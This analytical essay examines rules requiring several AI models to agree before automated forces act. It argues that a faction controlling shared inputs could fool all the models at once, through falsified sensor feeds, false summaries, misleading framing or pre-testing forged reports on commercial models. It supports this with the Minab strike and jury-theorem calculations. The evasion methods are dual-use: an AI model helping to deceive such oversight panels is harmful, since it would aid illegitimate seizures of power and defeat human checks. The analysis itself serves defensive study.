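# Shared inputs and false agreement among independent AI models

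## Why require several AI models to agree, and what does the rule assume?

A concurrence requirement is a rule that an action goes ahead only if several separate AI models each approve it. It is one proposed safeguard against coups in a state that relies on automated security forces. Before drones or robots use force, models from different developers must each judge that the facts justify the order. A faction is a small group inside or close to the state that tries to use the state's forces without lawful authority. The rule makes it harder for a faction to seize power by tampering with a single model, but it may do much less if the faction instead controls the information the models receive.

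### Why coups have needed many people

In a coup, a small group illegally seizes control of a state. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, described two main kinds in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send troops to take key buildings and declare over the radio that the old government has fallen. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state wears down the courts and the legislature until no check remains. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela.

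Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why soldiers go along with a coup. Soldiers dread fighting one another, so each wants to end up on the winning side, and plotters therefore try to shape their expectations about who will win. They capture a radio station and announce, without exaggerating too wildly, that the senior generals support them. Some gather the top commanders in a room, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and watch whether anybody objects. A tenth of an army can prevail this way over a majority that prefers the old government, because nobody in the majority knows what the others think. The need for human cooperation was therefore always an imperfect check, since plotters could sometimes get that cooperation by giving people a false picture of events.

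Still, the check is strong in some countries. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but observe that militaries rarely even attempt one in mature democracies. They attribute this to soldiers, who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Cooperation also matters after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread.

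Automated forces could remove this check. A robot that fully replaces a soldier follows whatever rules its makers gave it, and Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to program such robots to obey the head of state. Forethought names three sources of risk. Leaders might obtain AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone at a developer might train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Plotters would not need to control the whole army. A few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson reckons that 10% of an automated force would be enough if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis.

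*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, approaches the same worry from the model's side. It argues that people who grab power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that advanced AI could make all these people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks, as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The online edition covers the company's general-access models. Anthropic adds that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, and a military model could be one of them.

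The "many hands" argument is a reason to want models that can refuse. It also becomes a reason to want several different models once we add that copies of one model tend to refuse or comply together, so an army that runs on a single model has, in this sense, one potential refuser rather than many.

### From several suppliers to several approvals

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider to guard against secret loyalty. If one developer has subverted its systems, those from other developers should still be sound. Under the heading "balance of production", the report describes two layers of this safeguard. Several companies should supply the autonomous forces, so that no single supplier could bring about a coup. Those suppliers should also rely on several AI projects, because one project whose models designed every company's robots could subvert them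 all. Where projects of similar ability exist, their systems could monitor each other in high-stakes settings.

Forethought also recommends spreading command. Large groups of autonomous weapons might obey an order only after several people had approved it, and a court might hold a veto. Combining the two ideas, so that the approvals come from models of different makes, gives a concurrence requirement. *AI in Government*, a post by prue (2025) on the forum LessWrong, proposes something similar called "ensemble governance", in which officials base critical decisions on the outputs of several diverse models and a human stays accountable.

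The main reason to give this job to machines is speed, since a panel of models can keep pace when a panel of officers may not. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a human who approves only the final strike comes in too late, after algorithms have positioned forces and ranked targets, but that requiring human approval of every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised a related worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

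Buying from several developers is already normal practice in the United States. In May 2026 the Department of Defense signed agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026). The headline of DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) gives the number as eight. The department said it wanted to avoid depending on one vendor, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2026) that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". The agreements followed a dispute with Anthropic over safety restrictions on military use, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. These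 reasons concern supply. A department with several models can use whichever it likes for a given task, and requiring the models to agree would remove that freedom.

Engineers have built something close to the rule for use in cloud computing, where AI agents now change live systems. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must fix a database's connection fault and proposes to open the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to edit firewall rules and the command has no syntax errors, so ordinary checks let it through. In the paper's design, the agent must submit its proposal with an evidence file containing its observations, tool outputs and reasons. A panel of models from different families then votes, each in a role such as security auditor or database administrator. A separate gate carries out the change only if the votes satisfy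 the rule.

He and Yu tested the design on 500 scenarios. A single checking model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was between about 1.5 and 4 seconds, depending on the change's risk. These results are good evidence that a varied panel catches mistakes one model would miss, but weaker evidence about how a panel performs when somebody is lying to it. This is because all the models judge the same proposal and the same evidence file, which is compiled by the agent that wants the change. Each model may also consult system records, but the central control software fetches these in advance. He and Yu's list of threats includes an attacker feeding the panel stale or incorrect evidence to obtain a false approval, which is a model's approval of an action that the true facts do not justify.

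*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) defines such a voting rule precisely. A proposal fails if any model with a veto rejects it or if at least *r* models reject it. It passes if neither happens and at least *k* models approve it. Otherwise, the system escalates the decision. If three models must all agree, *k* is 3 and *r* is 1, so one rejection stops the action. Approval means that the action is ready for authorisation "under recorded inputs", but the vote does not establish whether those inputs are true.

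### One decision, from event to action

Suppose a state has automated troops, and the law lets them seal off the parliament building only if three AI models from three developers all approve. Nobody has tampered with the models, none has a hidden loyalty, and each would refuse an order it recognised as part of a coup. Parliament is about to vote, and a faction wants soldiers at the doors first. All three models receive the same false report of an armed attack on the building.

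If the system works as its designers intended, the decision passes through seven stages:

1. **Event.** Something happens at the parliament, or nothing does.
2. **Sensor.** Cameras, microphones and guards with radios pick up some part of it.
3. **Database.** A computer stores the recordings and messages, with a time, a place and a source for each.
4. **Summary.** An analyst, or another AI model, selects some of the entries and condenses them into a paragraph.
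5. **Prompt.** Software joins that paragraph to the proposed order, the legal standard and the question the models must answer.
6. **Verdict.** Each model reads the prompt and approves or rejects the order.
7. **Action.** A gate counts the verdicts and, if it finds three approvals, releases the troops.

The data layer is everything between an event and the text or images a model reads, from the sensor to the prompt. In real forces, a few large software platforms may handle much of this layer. The differences among the three developers matter only when the models produce a verdict.

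A report's evidence root is the original observation or document it derives from, such as camera footage or a guard's radio call. Its lineage is the recorded path from that root to the report the model receives. A channel is a complete path from event to model, with its own sensors, transmission and custody, meaning the people and machines that hold the material along the way. Shared input is material that reaches two or more of the approving models from the same source. In the parliament case, the three models share a single channel, and all of their input is shared.

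### Corrupt, bypass or deceive

A faction could try to corrupt the models by planting a secret loyalty during training or altering a model after delivery. Buying from several developers is meant to make this harder, since the faction would have to succeed three times without anyone noticing.

Plotters could also bypass the models. Forethought describes plotters who hack into military robots, disable some and seize the rest, and others who secretly build their own force. A head of state might simply abolish the rule. In each case, the troops can move without the models' verdicts. A separate literature covers defences against corruption and bypass, including audits, computer security and oversight of weapons production.

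The remaining method, which is the subject here, is to deceive the models. The faction leaves the models and the gate unchanged and arranges for the models to read something that makes approval look right. Forethought also warns that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that lead AI systems to support a coup, and it asks what a system should do if it lacks the context to judge whether an action is illegal. In one of its scenarios, a head of state launches a cyberattack, lets a foreign power take the blame and uses the emergency to claim special powers.

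A model's willingness to refuse helps little in such a case. Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by its process, accountability and openness, but in the parliament case the model's information about all three comes from the faction. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem. Its absolute prohibitions, which include helping a group seize illegitimate control, apply only when Claude knows it is doing so or thinks it quite likely, so Claude could contribute "unknowingly" to such an outcome without breaking them. Anthropic also tells Claude to suspect manipulation if its reasoning leads towards helping one group gain outsized power. But a model that reads of gunmen in the parliament would be reasoning towards protecting legislators, which would not seem suspicious.

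The faction can build the deception at different points in the data layer.

With a **falsified sensor feed**, the faction replaces the live camera pictures with invented or old footage of armed men. The database stores the footage correctly and the summary describes it accurately. The evidence root itself is false, so a model that checks the summary against the original recording will find gunmen there too.

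In a **false intelligence summary**, someone writes that attackers have taken the east entrance, although the cameras show an ordinary morning and the database holds an accurate record of it. A model could catch the lie by checking the recordings, but it has nothing to compare the summary with if that is all it receives.

**Misleading framing** is selecting, ordering or wording facts or instructions in a way that misleads, even if every fact is true. For example, a guard may really have reported a man with a rifle at eight o'clock. The prompt's writer could include that report but omit the police message from half past eight, which reported an arrest and no further danger. The writer could also ask the models to approve a "protective cordon" without mentioning that it will keep members from reaching the chamber before the vote.

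### The assumption behind the rule

In all three versions, the models approve, the gate counts three approvals, and the troops move. An auditor who later examined each model would find nothing wrong with any of them. Reliability engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

People who write about panels of models know this kind of failure well, but they tend to look for the common cause inside the models. He and Yu trace correlated errors to shared training data, architectures, prompts and biases, of which only the prompts lie in the data layer. Prue imagines several governments whose AI systems all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, because the systems have similar designs and were trained on overlapping texts. The natural remedy there is model diversity, meaning the use of models that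 differ in developer, training data and architecture. Prue also asks for diversity among the contractors between the model developers and the government, which comes closer to the parliament's problem.

The concurrence requirement implicitly assumes that separate models are separate witnesses. If three people watch a building from different windows and all report gunmen, their agreement is good evidence that gunmen were there. If they had all relied on one guard's written statement instead, their agreement would show mainly that the statement was convincing. The three models in the example are like the people relying on the statement. To make them more like separate witnesses, the state would need input diversity, meaning differences among the channels that inform them, and buying from three developers does not provide that.

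## Who controls what the models see?

The three models in the parliament example read the same false report. Who could have put it there depends on where it entered the data layer. Armed forces arrange their data differently and keep most of the details secret, so the account below describes a typical arrangement rather than any particular army's. It adds two steps to the path from event to model. Labelling means attaching a description to a stored item, such as "armed man" or "school". Retrieval means searching the store and choosing which items to pass on.

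### From the sensor to the prompt

The people who install, aim and maintain a camera control what it records, as does anyone who controls its cable or radio link. A faction that holds the parliament's guard post could point a camera at a wall or play old footage into the line. The false footage would mislead only those who rely on that camera, and footage from a second camera may contradict it. Tampering leaves mostly physical or technical traces, such as a maintenance entry, a gap in the signal, or shadows at the wrong angle for the time of day. But if the faction swaps the footage before a computer first stores it, the later logs will look clean because every copy matches the first.

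Database administrators and the contractors who run the servers can alter or delete stored footage. Analysts can usually edit the entries they maintain. Everyone who looks up a changed entry gets the new version, possibly for years. A well-run database keeps the old version and logs who changed it and when, which helps if administrators can't alter the log and somebody reads it. But a log of edits can't show that an entry has become outdated, such as one that was true ten years ago and hasn't been edited since.

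Analysts write some labels by hand, and computer-vision models generate others by detecting objects in images. An analyst who mislabels a building misleads the people who look up that building, while an engineer who retrains the vision model, or lowers its threshold for marking an object as a weapon, affects every image it processes afterward. The system may record which analyst or model version produced a label. The image survives, so anyone who opens it can catch the error, but an approving model that receives only the label cannot.

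A faction can use retrieval to mislead without entering anything false. Engineers decide which databases the search covers, how it ranks results and who may see what. If one of them removes the police log from the search, the software will find the guard's report of a man with a rifle but miss the arrest half an hour later. Every query through that search will have the same gap. The change leaves an altered setting and perhaps a saved list of search results, but it is hard to tell from that list what is missing.

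The summary's author and the author's supervisor control what it says, as does whoever wrote the model's instructions if a model writes it. The summary reaches everyone who reads it instead of the sources. A reviewer can compare it with those sources if it cites them. Falsehoods also enter summaries by accident. In *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026), the false claims came from an AI model, and a human analyst built on them.

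The last stage is the prompt, where an operator's wording of the order affects one decision, but a developer's edit to the template around it affects every decision that uses that template. Each finished prompt is only text and takes little storage, so the state can keep a copy of every one, and an investigator could read it in minutes.

A faction therefore faces a trade-off. If it fakes the sensor feed, there is no true recording from that camera to contradict it, but other sensors may have recorded something different. If it waits and rewrites the summary or the prompt, it may need only one person's help, but the originals stay in the database, where an inquiry could find them. That may not deter plotters much, because an inquiry that opens a week after the vote is too late to keep the troops from the doors.

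### Three vendors on one platform

Suppose the state began with one approving model and later replaced it with three. Corrupting the verdicts is now harder, which is Forethought's reason for buying from several providers. But if all three models connect to one platform, the same technicians still maintain the cameras, the same administrators run the database and the same template produces the prompt. A faction can then reach all three models with a single edit, which takes no more work than reaching one did.

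Armed forces have good reasons to build a single platform anyway, and the United States has gone a long way towards one. Its military uses the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence, find targets and plan strikes. Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), a Pentagon AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems by September 2026. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command (a regional or functional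 headquarters) already uses it.

In 2024 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. These inputs may be diverse at the sensor stage, and a faction would struggle to fake 179 feeds. But Maven brings the feeds together in one map-based interface, so whoever controls the labels, search or summaries there could change what the models see without faking any feed.

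Palantir, a data-analysis company, is the main software contractor. Two government bodies used to share responsibility. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licences and managed the text functions. A March 2026 memo ordered oversight of the whole system to move to the AI office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. The old split was presumably awkward to administer, but it put image labels and text under different managers.

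Ordinary users also have some control. According to CSIS, Palantir's documentation describes one tool for analysing documents that users upload and another that lets them build and release functions that run on language models, without writing code. In one Palantir demonstration, Maven imported object detections from an outside AI system, and a language model then answered questions about them, treating the other model's labels as fact. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, although far fewer must be able to change material that others rely on.

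For most of this period, the language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude's job there was largely to scan and summarise documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. So Claude worked at the retrieval and summary stages, before any decision. If a model at those stages supplies information to three approving models, its mistakes reach all three.

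After the department fell out with Anthropic, officials planned to move all classified work off the company's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other models were already in use. In June the government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it had used Grok, from Elon Musk's company, to support strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*). In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini in a single Pentagon portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Oracle was the eighth company in the May agreements for the classified networks, and DefenseScoop reports that technology from all eight is to go into the same two network environments.

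Models on the same network do not necessarily share inputs, because they could read different databases. The public has little means of checking. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) says the department has not told Congress or the public how it uses these tools. Palantir advertises its software as able to work with any model, but when CSIS examined the question, it was still unclear which of the newer models would run inside Maven. If several did, adding a second and third model as approvers would be fairly easy, and by default each would get its inputs from Maven.

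### One wrong record at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ slightly.

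The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall cut it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that separate entrances, a playground and sports markings also became visible from above. The US military's database kept listing the site as a Guard facility.

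According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst flagged the changes in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without updating its entry.

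The entry then went through the normal process. Former officers told Albergotti that Central Command probably kept the compound on a target list built up over decades, which military lawyers could examine, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. Defense One (2026) describes how one directorate turns the target database into a war plan and another turns the plan into orders for units. Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, summarised by EconoTimes, reported that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Staff took minutes to finish a list that had taken hours in earlier wars, and some trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

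Many people and at least one AI system had a chance to stop the strike, but there were far more reviews than new checks of the building. Albergotti observes that reviewers who had outdated information and no comparison of new and old photographs had little reason to doubt the target. Their agreement mostly repeated one old entry, so more reviewers with the same information would probably have agreed too.

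Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Shared data therefore does not explain the whole failure, because some people had reason to doubt the intelligence and the process let others proceed without resolving those doubts.

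Sources disagree about how much AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the internal review, later said overreliance on Maven was one of the causes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of Bloomberg's findings, includes Palantir's statement and also reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If both statements are accurate, those staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

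The reported fault was outdated intelligence, and none of these accounts alleges that anyone falsified the record. The details rest largely on anonymous officials and on journalists' work with satellite images, because the Pentagon had still not published its findings when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war on 26 November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

Minab involved an error rather than fraud, which limits what it can prove about coups. The entry had once been true, so nobody had to insert it, and no suspicious edit stood out in a log. A faction that invented gunmen at the parliament would have to create a record with a date and an author. But the case also suggests that plotters could act less conspicuously, by leaving a convenient old entry alone and keeping the correction in a system nobody else reads.

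### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

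Only some of this involves reading different data. An AI system that re-examines an existing file may notice that the newest photograph is seven years old or that two entries disagree, but it cannot tell that a consistent, recently dated file is false. Albergotti mentions that Reuters found the Minab school in Iranian business listings, an open source that did not come from the American target database. A check that consulted those listings would have had a real chance of preventing the strike. The Yeshiva World does not specify how much the automated re-check relies on new sources and how much on the old files.

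Protection against a faction also depends on who connects the sources. Business listings that arrive through Maven pass through its search and summaries, so someone who controls those stages could filter the listings out. When data is stale by accident, nobody is filtering out the listings that would correct it, so adding them may help a good deal against stale data but much less against a faction.

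Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, so a mistake it flags in one operation may remain there and mislead the next user. The same limit would prevent a person who subverted Maven from using it to rewrite the master record. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies current tasks can speed up that kind of error.

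### Falsifying a record and altering a model

A faction that wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model needs access to the developer's training process, or to the model's stored parameters after delivery. It also needs people who can make the change and hide it from testers, and it must succeed with every developer's model. Falsifying a record requires only one account with permission to edit and someone who can write a plausible entry. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the work is the same however many models must approve.

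The faction's position within the state matters more than its technical skill. The state's own forces usually own the cameras, employ the analysts and approve the prompt's wording. A senior intelligence officer may not have to break into anything, because he can order a subordinate to write the summary. The developers are private companies outside the chain of command. A concurrence requirement therefore puts the judgement partly outside the faction's control, but the faction can still control the evidence.

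False records are in some ways less useful to a faction than disloyal models. A false record works for only one order, so the faction must invent another for the next, whereas a disloyal model could approve anything its makers wanted for years. Records about a famous building in a capital also have many readers, some of whom can see the building for themselves. The two kinds of attack can overlap. An engineer who tampers with the vision model that labels images has altered a model, but the approving models receive the result as bad data.

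There is little evidence on whether falsifying data is easier than tampering with the models. Who can edit which records in Maven, and what the system logs when they do, is not public. The figure of 80,000 users counts everyone who can open the software, whether or not they can edit records. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, said integrating a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work. This suggests there may be strict controls around models, but he was describing installation, not tampering. At Minab, a wrong entry survived for years and passed many reviewers, but that is little guide to how soon someone would catch a deliberate forgery. The claim that falsifying data is easier is therefore an inference from who has access and what skills each attack requires. The inference is fairly strong for a faction of generals or ministers, and weaker for a foreign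 hacker who starts with access to neither the records nor the models.

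## How much does agreement prove when every model has the same evidence?

The usual argument that three approvals are stronger evidence of an attack on the parliament than one comes from a theorem about juries. The theorem requires the votes to be independent, and a shared feed breaks that condition.

### Condorcet's jurors and jurors in a courtroom

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is right 92% of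 the time.

A concurrence requirement means all three models must approve an order, not just a majority, but like majority voting, it relies on the models making independent mistakes. If each model wrongly approves 5% of baseless orders and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one baseless order in 8,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who do not influence each other may still not be independent, because anything that affects several of them at once can correlate their votes. Its examples include witness reports that everyone hears, a common language or method, and noise or heat in the room. The approving models' shared feed can likewise correlate their verdicts, even if the models never communicate.

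*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes Condorcet's theorem in this case. It contrasts jurors who each inspect a crime scene from a different position, and so find separate items of evidence, with jurors who all hear the same evidence in court. The courtroom jurors are not independent in Condorcet's sense. An outsider who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten of them vote "not guilty" will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to vote the same way. If Condorcet's condition held, the ten votes would not help the outsider predict the eleventh.

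In Dietrich and List's model, the true state of the world influences the evidence, and only the evidence influences the jurors' votes. The "ideal" vote is the one a perfect interpreter of the evidence would cast, which can differ from the correct vote. For example, a perfect interpreter may vote to convict an innocent person whose hair the wind blew onto the crime scene. Each juror has a better than even chance of matching the ideal vote, and the jurors' errors of interpretation are independent once the evidence is fixed.

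Under these assumptions, the majority of a large enough jury will almost certainly match the ideal vote. But as the jury grows, its chance of being correct approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors brings the group closer to the best reading of the evidence but does not improve the evidence. Earlier work had studied jurors who copy an opinion leader or belong to one school of thought. If these forms of dependence were not too strong, they generally made a jury approach certainty more slowly, whereas shared evidence lowers the level it approaches.

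When the evidence is misleading, a larger jury can do worse than a single juror. Suppose a convincing forgery leaves each juror with only a 30% chance of being right. A majority of eleven jurors will be right only about 8% of the time, because the few who see through the forgery are usually outvoted, just as a few jurors who made scattered mistakes would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes are plausibly independent only when all the shared facts are held fixed, but some of those facts will be misleading, and voters who face them are more often wrong than right.

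### The parliament example in numbers

The same reasoning applies to the order to seal off the parliament. Suppose there is no attack. Let *q* be the chance that someone has falsified the feed to show one, *a* the chance that a model approves when the feed shows an attack, and *e* the chance that a model wrongly approves on an honest feed. If the models err independently once the feed is fixed, the chance that all *n* of them approve is

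*q*·*a*ⁿ + (1 − *q*)·*e*ⁿ

The left-hand term covers a falsified feed and the right-hand term covers an honest one. Adding models shrinks the right-hand term very quickly because *e* is small, but it hardly shrinks the left-hand term because *a* is close to 1.

The table uses *q* = 0.01, *a* = 0.98 and *e* = 0.05. These values are illustrative, since nobody has published a rate at which factions falsify military feeds. The table also gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable unanimous approval is when an attack is real than when it is not. This ratio assumes that the feed shows every real attack. The last two columns use a prior of 1 in 1,000, which is the probability that such an alarm is genuine before any model votes.

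| Models that must approve | Chance of false approval | Likelihood ratio | Chance the attack is real after approval | The same, if nobody could falsify the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 16.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.95% | 98.7 | 9.0% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.90% | 100 | 9.1% | 99.97% |

Going from one model to three is worthwhile because it cuts false approvals by more than four-fifths. Most of the single model's false approvals are its own mistakes about honest feeds, and the other two models catch nearly all of those. Almost 99% of the false approvals that remain with three models come from falsified feeds. A fourth and fifth model add little because they are no better at detecting falsified feeds than the first three.

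The likelihood ratio cannot rise above 1/*q*, which is 100 here. Dividing *a*ⁿ by the formula above gives 1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(*e*/*a*)ⁿ), and the term with the exponent approaches zero as *n* grows. Five approvals leave only a 9% chance of a real attack, even though each model is so accurate. Among 100,000 alarms, 100 are genuine, and all five models approve about 90 of them. Of the other 99,900 alarms, 999 have falsified feeds, and all five models approve about 903 of those. False approvals outnumber true ones by about ten to one because falsified feeds are about ten times as common as real attacks.

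The 9% depends heavily on that starting ratio. If one alarm in ten were genuine, five approvals would leave a 92% chance that the attack was real. The state can do little about how often attackers strike, but it may be able to make forgery harder. If it reduced *q* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and one alarm in 1,000 were still genuine, five approvals would leave a 91% chance that the attack was real. With *q* left at 1 in 100, going from three models to five raises that chance only from 9.0% to 9.1%.

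Dietrich and List derive the same limit for juries. They observe that if a court convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds some threshold, such as 95%, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction if the evidence misleads often enough. To reach 95% confidence in the parliament example, the state would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. No number of models can reach that ratio unless falsified feeds are rarer than about 1 in 19,000.

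### Where the formula is too kind

The formula treats the models' mistakes on an honest feed as independent, which they probably are not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had language models pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, were each right 91–93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

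Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the actual number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. By this formula, the three models count as about 1.4 independent judges. This figure measures how much statistical information the votes contain and does not directly predict how accurate the panel's verdict will be. The task was also very different from judging footage of an attack, so the numbers may not apply there.

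If they did carry over, two models in the parliament example that each err on 5% of honest feeds would err together on about 2.9% of them, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. If the third model shared their errors to a similar degree, all three might wrongly approve on roughly 2% of honest feeds. In that case, shared mistakes would produce more false approvals than forgery did, and the 0.95% in the table would be too low even if nobody tampered with the cameras.

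The formula also gives a forgery the same chance of winning approval as a real attack. A forgery may do better, because the forger can leave out the confusion of a real attack, in which smoke blocks cameras, witnesses contradict each other, and some reports arrive late.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that further agreement can lower confidence when there is even a small chance of a shared bias. They consider a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out a culprit from a row of people. Using published experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a small fraction of line-ups, however, the procedure is flawed, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased like this, confidence in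 the suspect's guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten provide less evidence than three. Ten witnesses are very unlikely to all pick the suspect in a fair line-up, even if the suspect is guilty, but quite likely to do so in a biased one. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court of antiquity, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn.

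The same thing happens in the parliament example if we lower each model's chance of approving after a real attack to 90% and raise its chance of approving a well-made forgery to 99%. With *q* and *e* unchanged, the likelihood ratio is 74 for three unanimous approvals, 62 for five and 39 for ten. Unanimous approval still favours a real attack, so the gate doesn't need the Sanhedrin's rule, but each further approval after the third lowers the ratio.

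### When the faction already has the feed

So far, *q* has described the uncertainty of someone who does not know whether the feed is honest. A faction that has taken over the feed knows it is not, so *q* is 1 for its order. The honest-feed term disappears, and the chance of unanimous approval is *a*ⁿ. If *a* is 0.98, that chance is 98% for one model, 94% for three and 90% for five.

The state would need 35 models to push the faction's chance below one half. With that many, it would also turn down more than half of the requests to defend the parliament against real attackers, because the models respond to the forgery and a real attack in the same way. The likelihood ratio is therefore *a*ⁿ/*a*ⁿ, which is 1 for any number of models. If the feed shows gunmen whether or not there are any, unanimous approval leaves the chance of a real attack at 1 in 1,000.

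If the approving models resemble commercially available ones, a faction could further improve its odds by testing draft reports on the commercial models and submitting one that they all accept.

A safeguard against ordinary errors, such as a faulty sensor, should be judged by its average performance. The worst case, *q* = 1, matters more when a faction can choose when to act, because it will send its order on the day it controls the feed. Orders to surround a parliament are also rare in normal times, so plotters may be behind an unusually large share of them. Even if tampering is very rare across all military feeds, it could be common in those behind orders like this one.

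Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous vote looks the same whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong. The people overseeing the vote therefore cannot tell from the result which is the case.

### What reports can and cannot contain

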